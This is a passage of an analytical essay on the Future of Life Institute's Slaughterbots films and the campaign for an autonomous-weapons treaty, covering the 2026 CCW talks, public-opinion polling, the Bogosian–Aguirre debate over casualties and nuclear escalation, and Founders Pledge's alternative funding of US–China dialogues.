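Løvold belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of this account are second-hand because the meeting was closed. But *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, also reports that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

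The verb got most of the attention, but the majority had made a more important concession by 2:00, when it had given up "protocol" but still had "negotiate". A CCW protocol binds the states that join it, whereas an "instrument" can be a set of guidelines. "Elaborate" is not necessarily a weak word at the UN. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted one. Unlike that committee, the CCW's experts don't know whether they are writing a treaty.

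Løvold blames both powers in the title, though only Russia appears as an objector in the final hours. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. American pressure is easier to see earlier, in the weakening of the September report, the five-year proposal and the bracketed text. The United States might have accepted the 2:00 version, which already left open whether the outcome would be legally binding, but nobody outside the room can tell, because Russia's refusal meant the Americans didn't have to state a position.

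### Achievement or failure

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, also called the result a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

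Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". This was consistent with its position before the conference, when it urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify an outcome, calling such mandates a waste of resources. In Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement" that would "drag out discussions for years". The statement still calls the weapons "slaughterbots", after the first film, and says they are already killing civilians.

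The successive mandates give the official reading some support. In 2021 states agreed to work on "possible measures", in 2023 on "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 on "an instrument". This is progress, but at this rate a treaty seems unlikely to be in force before the weapons are common. Campaigners also lost less on the last night than it might seem, because even the 2:00 text contained the words "by consensus". If Russia had accepted it, Russia or the United States could still have refused the finished text in 2028. But FLI wanted a binding treaty, and the conference failed to achieve that aim.

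### What the films could have changed

A film could produce a CCW treaty only by changing the position of every government prepared to veto one. Russell had run into this difficulty in 2015, before he made the first film, when he spoke to CCW delegates. He appealed to national self-interest, arguing that cheap, scalable weapons would make every country less secure. Afterwards he was "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British, who he suspected wanted to stay ahead of any enemy that developed AI weapons. *Slaughterbots* makes much the same argument far more vividly, but if Russell was right about American and British motives, the argument had not failed with them for lack of vividness.

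Disbelief in the weapons was probably never the campaign's main obstacle. The Russian ambassador's outburst did dismiss the technology as decades away, and a film about existing technology directly answers that objection. But the war in Ukraine has since made the objection much harder to maintain, and Russia still refuses to negotiate. The opponents now rest their case on existing law.

Russell had a precedent for persuading a great power to give up a weapon. American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, and his successor, Richard Nixon, renounced them three years later because he thought they reduced American security. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered a compromise that would ban only weapons below a certain weight and explosive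 payload. This would have outlawed the film's drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. The compromise was a more promising way to deal with a veto than reaching a wider audience, because it offered the vetoing states a concession. Russell had reservations, since accepting it would mean conceding that machines may decide whom to kill. In 2022 he judged that policy advocacy, public outreach and small-group expert talks had "all yielded little progress so far".

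Support clearly grew among the other governments, though less neatly than the counts suggest. Russell put the number in favour of a ban at 30 in early 2022, a few months after Human Rights Watch had listed 40 that wanted new law of some kind. By October 2026 Løvold gave a total of 130, including countries outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch had noted in 2021 that dozens more states had endorsed a treaty through regional groups, so part of the later rise may come from governments individually stating support they had earlier expressed through those groups.

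Even an accurate count of supportive governments wouldn't show what the films contributed. Most of the recorded growth in support came after the sequel, but it also came after the Red Cross called for binding rules in 2021 and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both events are at least as likely as the films to have influenced foreign ministries. FLI had also borrowed its demand from the Red Cross, whose president presented it in person at the 2021 conference. A government that adopts this position may have got it from the film, the Red Cross or a neighbour, and its official statement would read the same in each case.

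The Dutch case is the most suggestive. The Netherlands changed its policy around the time of the sequel and went on to chair the expert group that wrote the rolling text, so any influence on Dutch policy mattered. Jones reports that a Dutch newspaper quoted Mark Brakel, then FLI's director of European policy, as the government changed its position. This shows that FLI was part of the Dutch debate, but not that Brakel or the film caused the change, and Jones doesn't claim that they did. Governments seldom reverse a weapons policy within three weeks, so the Dutch were probably reconsidering theirs before the sequel came out. Jones did say that the press coverage placed the film "well to influence" delegates at the Review Conference, but that was a hope expressed before the conference.

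Russell's claim that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator in news articles is easier to believe. The articles then at least showed the kind of weapon under discussion. Some diplomats presumably saw them, but that is far from showing that the film changed any votes.

The films were only part of FLI's effort to influence governments. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and others, where ministers called for negotiations to start in November, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). If FLI has changed any foreign ministry's position, meetings like this are a more likely cause than the films, though the films may have helped FLI get invited to them.

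### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want a treaty can write one without the states that don't, which leaves opponents with no veto. In 1996 a CCW conference restricted landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to Ottawa and challenged them to finish a ban within about a year. They signed the treaty in December 1997, under heavy pressure from a movement that six non-governmental organisations had started a few years earlier. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled, and it led to a treaty in 2008.

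The General Assembly is another way to avoid the need for consensus, since a majority there can open negotiations or adopt a finished text. Opponents of nuclear weapons used this route to get the treaty that prohibits them. In 1996 the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after a consensus body had failed to. That treaty has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

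Human Rights Watch has recommended leaving the CCW since the 2021 failure, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico said then they were open to it. Days before the 2026 conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. FLI joined these calls on 21 November. Tegmark asked frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", apparently the General Assembly, though he didn't name it.

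The United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out of a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Neither ever joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five European countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving it. Supporters reply that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even among countries that never sign. That may work for armies that care about their reputation, but it would do less to achieve the purpose Russell gave in 2017, keeping large quantities of these drones off the market, because a country outside the treaty can go on making and selling them.

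A film would matter more on this route than it has in Geneva. Each government that joins extends the treaty's reach, so public pressure in Brazil or Norway would help even if Russia ignored it.

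## Whether the campaign changed minds and was worth the effort

Public pressure could help bring willing governments into a treaty written without Russia. The films could have added to that pressure only by turning viewers against autonomous weapons or making existing opponents care more. A good way to test this would be to show *Slaughterbots* to a random half of a large group, show the other half something else, and question everyone afterwards and preferably again some months later.

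### What the public already thought

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a simpler experiment in about 2013, several years before the film. Critics were accusing the campaign of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots". Gregory McNeal had written in Forbes that Human Rights Watch relied on "scare tactics". Carpenter pointed out on the blog Duck of Minerva that the criticism makes sense only if people fear "killer robots" more than "autonomous weapons".

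She asked 1,000 Americans, through the polling company YouGov, how they felt about letting machines make targeting decisions. The question used dry military language for half of them and "lethal robots" for the other half. A second question, about the campaign for a ban, used "autonomous weapons" for one half and "killer robots" for the other. The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and most supported the idea of a campaign for a ban.

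Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern rather than manufacturing it. That answers McNeal, but it also limits how much public opposition can be credited to the film, because a majority of Americans opposed these weapons four years before it came out. The film may still have made the issue matter more to people, which a question about approval doesn't measure.

Her experiment can't establish what effect the film had, though. With 500 people in each group, a difference must be about six percentage points to clearly exceed chance, so she could have missed a small effect. Two words in a survey question are also a much weaker stimulus than an eight-minute film in which drones kill students.

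Later polls found similar opposition. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, cited one in which 61% opposed the weapons and 22% favoured them, and a European Union poll in which 73% supported a treaty banning them. Stop Killer Robots commissioned both. The polls don't show whether opinion had shifted since Carpenter's survey, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. Aguirre also cited a study arguing that opinions on autonomous weapons change easily, and he assumed that most people understood the subject poorly. If so, a vivid film could strengthen public opposition, but a government could weaken it by promising that robots will save its soldiers' lives.

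### Sensational or realistic

CNN called *Slaughterbots* "sensationalistic", but Jutta Weber, a media scholar at Paderborn University, thinks it corrected a worse distortion in Hollywood films. In *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, Weber (2023) argues that Hollywood's conscious, evil machines exaggerate what AI can do and so make the real technology seem harmless. Audiences wonder whether a computer could become conscious, and they overlook software that can already find a target. The drones in *Slaughterbots* only follow targeting instructions that somebody has given them.

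Russell and his FLI colleagues defended the film in much the same way in their 2018 reply to Scharre, which Weber quotes. They wrote that if even senior defence officials confused the risk with Skynet, nobody could expect the public and its elected representatives to decide well. This is a good defence of how the film portrays the technology, but it doesn't answer Scharre's complaint about the plot. A film can be accurate about what a drone does and still exaggerate how easily someone could murder thousands of people with it.

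Carpenter's readers raised the opposite worry, that comic-book language like "killer robots" would make a serious subject easy to dismiss. She replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. From her conversations with campaigners, she thought they had chosen the phrase mainly to attract journalists, and that this had worked. The film also succeeded in attracting press coverage.

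Weber praises the film's content but is much less positive about results. Six years after the film, she wrote that arms control advocates had had "little effect in the public and political arena so far". She didn't study the film's viewers, so her essay is evidence that it explained the weapons well, but not that audiences understood the explanation.

*Slaughterbots* also gave Stop Killer Robots a single recognisable object to oppose. The campaign modelled itself on earlier disarmament campaigns, but those had mostly opposed objects that people could photograph, such as landmines, while autonomy is a feature that many different weapons can have. The Phalanx gun on American warships, for instance, can already fire at fast-approaching threats without waiting for a person. The disadvantage of focusing on one weapon is that someone who has learned to fear palm-sized drones may not see why a treaty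 should cover a missile battery.

### The case against campaigning

Among effective altruists, the main dispute was about whether to campaign at all. Kyle Bogosian argued against campaigning in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 August 2017. The film wasn't out yet, so he was responding to FLI's earlier advocacy and to the open letter Musk had signed that month. Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit, and he disclosed that he had just started work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office.

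Bogosian drew on that service to reject the idea that killing by machine is especially immoral. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a direction centre checks the coordinates and a gun crew carries out the order. Nobody in the chain works out whether the killing is right. When bad procedures get innocent people killed, the commander responsible for those procedures often gets the blame, and Bogosian thought the engineer of a faulty weapon could be blamed in the same way.

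Bogosian took more seriously the worry that governments would start more wars if they had no soldiers to lose. If half of those who die in war are civilians, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war, as long as civilians went on dying at the same rate. Wars would then have to become more than twice as common before total deaths rose. In his own model, which also assumed that half of casualties were civilians, robots would increase total casualties only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought total casualties could either rise or fall. He added that remotely piloted weapons spare soldiers too, so a ban on autonomy alone wouldn't remove the temptation to start more wars.

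He also thought military testing might produce standards that made other AI systems safer, because machines built to kill would face stricter demands for safety and reliability than almost anything else.

One reader objected that automated systems work well until they suddenly fail. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms sent the American stock market down by about 10% within minutes, and it recovered in under an hour. The reader feared that autonomous weapons could similarly start a war between the United States and China and end it just as quickly, with 100 million people dead. The reader thought that requiring a person to approve each decision to kill would keep most of the benefits without that risk. Bogosian replied that soldiers also make terrible mistakes, and that an accident on this scale could happen only if armies automated their high command as well as their weapons.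 The reader expected an arms race to push them into doing so.

In a longer follow-up, Bogosian concluded that autonomous weapons were more likely to be a good development than a bad one, though he thought a neutral position was also reasonable. He now also criticised the campaign's methods, arguing that activists were mostly influencing Western democracies, where fear of military AI was already doing damage. His main example was Google, which had left Project Maven after its employees protested. The Pentagon programme supplied targeting data for strikes under human control. If public hostility held back Western armies, he argued, Russia and China would have less reason to accept limits on theirs. He wanted people who still opposed the weapons to work directly for a treaty and stop spreading general fear of them.

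This criticism, like FLI's hopes, depends on the campaign having changed Western attitudes. But Carpenter found widespread opposition before the campaign had much time to create any, and Bogosian gave no evidence that Google's employees were responding to FLI. Western hostility also has not stopped the Pentagon from setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Bogosian's worry about technology companies looks better founded. Founders Pledge reports that a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic centred on Anthropic's policy against letting AI kill without a human in the loop, though a company could easily adopt that policy without being influenced by a film.

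### FLI's reply

Aguirre wrote his 2020 essay because he and FLI had the impression that many effective altruists didn't think autonomous weapons were important. He argued that they could become weapons of mass destruction, that they make nuclear war more likely, and that governing them is practice for governing more advanced AI.

Aguirre's argument about nuclear war starts with battles between autonomous weapons. An army wants to predict what its own weapons will do without the enemy being able to. Aguirre expected this to produce weapons that react to each other unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene. He put the deaths from a large nuclear war at 1–7 billion, and cited estimates of 0.5–20% for the chance of one over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, the expected number of additional deaths would be roughly 500,000 to 150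 million.

In the comments on Aguirre's essay, Bogosian doubted that small drones could fly far enough for a massacre. He also responded to Aguirre's figures by counting the soldiers' lives that automation could save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. Bogosian accepted that Aguirre's 10% increase would outweigh this saving, but he thought 10% was too pessimistic, partly because a clash that kills fewer people should be less likely to escalate.

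A far smaller increase would be enough. Bogosian suggested 4 billion deaths and a 10% chance of nuclear war as middle values. On those figures, if autonomous weapons raised the chance from 10% to 10.02%, the additional expected deaths would cancel out the 650,000 lives saved. At the bottom of Aguirre's ranges, they would have to raise it from 0.5% to about 0.57%. Nobody can forecast nuclear war that precisely, so the disagreement is about whether autonomous weapons make escalation more or less likely, and neither man had strong evidence on that. Bogosian came to agree that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had counted.

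Stakes this large could make the campaign worthwhile even if the films had very little influence. Suppose a treaty would prevent 500,000 expected deaths, the low end of Aguirre's estimate, and a film raised the chance of that treaty by one in 10,000. The film would then save 50 lives in expectation, which would probably justify its budget. But the one in 10,000 is invented, and a real estimate would be very hard to make. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere (2021) listed the questions one would have to answer to estimate the impact of several organisations focused on the long-term future, but did not produce numerical estimates that could rank them. The calculation also assumes that the treaty would make nuclear war less likely, and a treaty without the United States and Russia would do little to prevent a war between them.

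The films leave this argument out, so viewers never see the danger that Aguirre thought was probably the most worrying.

Aguirre thought governments would need experience of cooperating before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He expected AGI, like autonomous weapons, to tempt them into secrecy and a race. Autonomous weapons offered military powers "the easiest possible opportunity" to practice cooperating, because the public disliked the weapons and few companies were making money from the kinds a treaty might ban.

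Bogosian doubted that a ban would be easy. Defence companies could start lobbying for the weapons, and armies would want them more as they became more useful. He also asked whether the landmine ban had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre preferred to compare a treaty with the Biological Weapons Convention, which he thought had taught governments something about controlling a dangerous technology. Another reader thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from science or commerce, where a weapons treaty might be the wrong tool. Aguirre agreed that the precedent would then matter less, but wanted to prepare for more than one possibility.

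So far, Bogosian has been closer to right about how easy a treaty would be. Six years after the essay, CCW members still haven't agreed to negotiate one. They may have learned about the limits of consensus, but Aguirre wanted a successful precedent. If this was the easiest case, a treaty on AGI will probably be harder.

### Whether the proposal should have come first

Some of Aguirre's readers could imagine supporting a treaty but thought FLI had gone about it in the wrong order. One wanted a workable proposal before any campaign. That reader doubted that requiring human control would achieve much, since an officer could press "confirm" every time without understanding what the software was doing. A useless treaty might also use up goodwill that governments and companies would need for regulating more dangerous AI later.

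Another reader had no confidence that FLI had seriously considered whether regulation could backfire, because it published dramatic viral videos alongside strongly worded articles with little analysis. The reader also feared that if people came to distrust FLI over weapons, they would trust it less on the risks of advanced AI, where its advice mattered more.

Aguirre answered that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever FLI does, even without a treaty. He expected each international agreement to make the next one easier, and said that experts had come up with good ideas once FLI brought them together. His essay outlined an agreement that would ban weapons like slaughterbots first, because major powers would gain relatively little from them, and would leave most missile defences alone. Negotiators would settle the cases in between.

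Aguirre also defended stirring up public feeling, which he considered a necessary step towards an agreement. Bogosian thought that stigmatising the weapons "in the Anglosphere popular imagination" before there was a treaty came close to giving them up unilaterally. He argued that a government that wants its rivals to accept limits must be able to threaten credibly to build the weapons itself. Aguirre found this strange, because a country can hardly propose a ban without first saying that something is wrong with the weapon.

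The demand for a proposal is a fair criticism of the 2017 film, which was made to alarm viewers but doesn't include a rule that would help. The criticism applies much less to the sequel, since by then FLI was asking for specific rules that the Red Cross had worked out. The concern about trust is harder to judge. The best example to support it is Scharre, an expert on these weapons who was provoked by the film into rebutting it publicly. Yet he has since called a ban on autonomous weapons that target people worth exploring, so the film evidently didn't put him off the idea for good.

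### What Founders Pledge funded instead

The charity Founders Pledge agreed with FLI about the danger but not about the remedy. Christian Ruhl set out the charity's position in May 2022 in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. The summary on its site, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, says a treaty banning killer robots is "not the most tractable solution" and advises donors to put their money elsewhere.

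Part of the reasoning was that the largest organisations in the field worked mostly on humanitarian harm. Very few people were studying how military AI might set off a war between great powers, for example by speeding up decisions or encouraging officers to trust a computer's judgement over their own. A diagram in the report separates "flashy" problems from "boring" but neglected ones. The charity wanted donors to pay for research on the boring ones and for confidence-building measures, which are modest steps rivals take to avoid misreading each other. It also wanted them to focus on the countries most likely to use the weapons, possibly starting with bilateral talks, which would avoid the CCW's consensus rule.

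Founders Pledge criticized the campaign's priorities using the film's vocabulary, calling the neglected dangers risks beyond "slaughterbots". In its 2026 article, it used the word for drones in Ukraine. The spread of the word is one of the few effects that clearly trace back to the film, and people who thought FLI was asking for the wrong thing used it too.

By 2026 Founders Pledge could point to a public commitment by President Biden and President Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The charity had earlier paid for unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese, known as Track II dialogues. Its head of research, Matt Lerner, describes the expense as "coffee, crullers, and conference rooms" and credits the commitment to years of patient work. Founders Pledge says the same position entered American law within weeks.

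That claim needs the same caution as FLI's claims for the films, because a funder is describing the success of its own grant, and the two presidents might have made the commitment without it. Still, the talks had a much shorter route to influence, since participants in a small meeting may be able to brief their governments directly. A film has to persuade the public, the public has to persuade ministers, and the ministers still face a veto in Geneva. The commitment also came from two major military powers, and it addresses the risk of nuclear war, which was central to Aguirre's case. But it covers only nuclear weapons, so it doesn't stop either country from building the drones shown in *Slaughterbots*.
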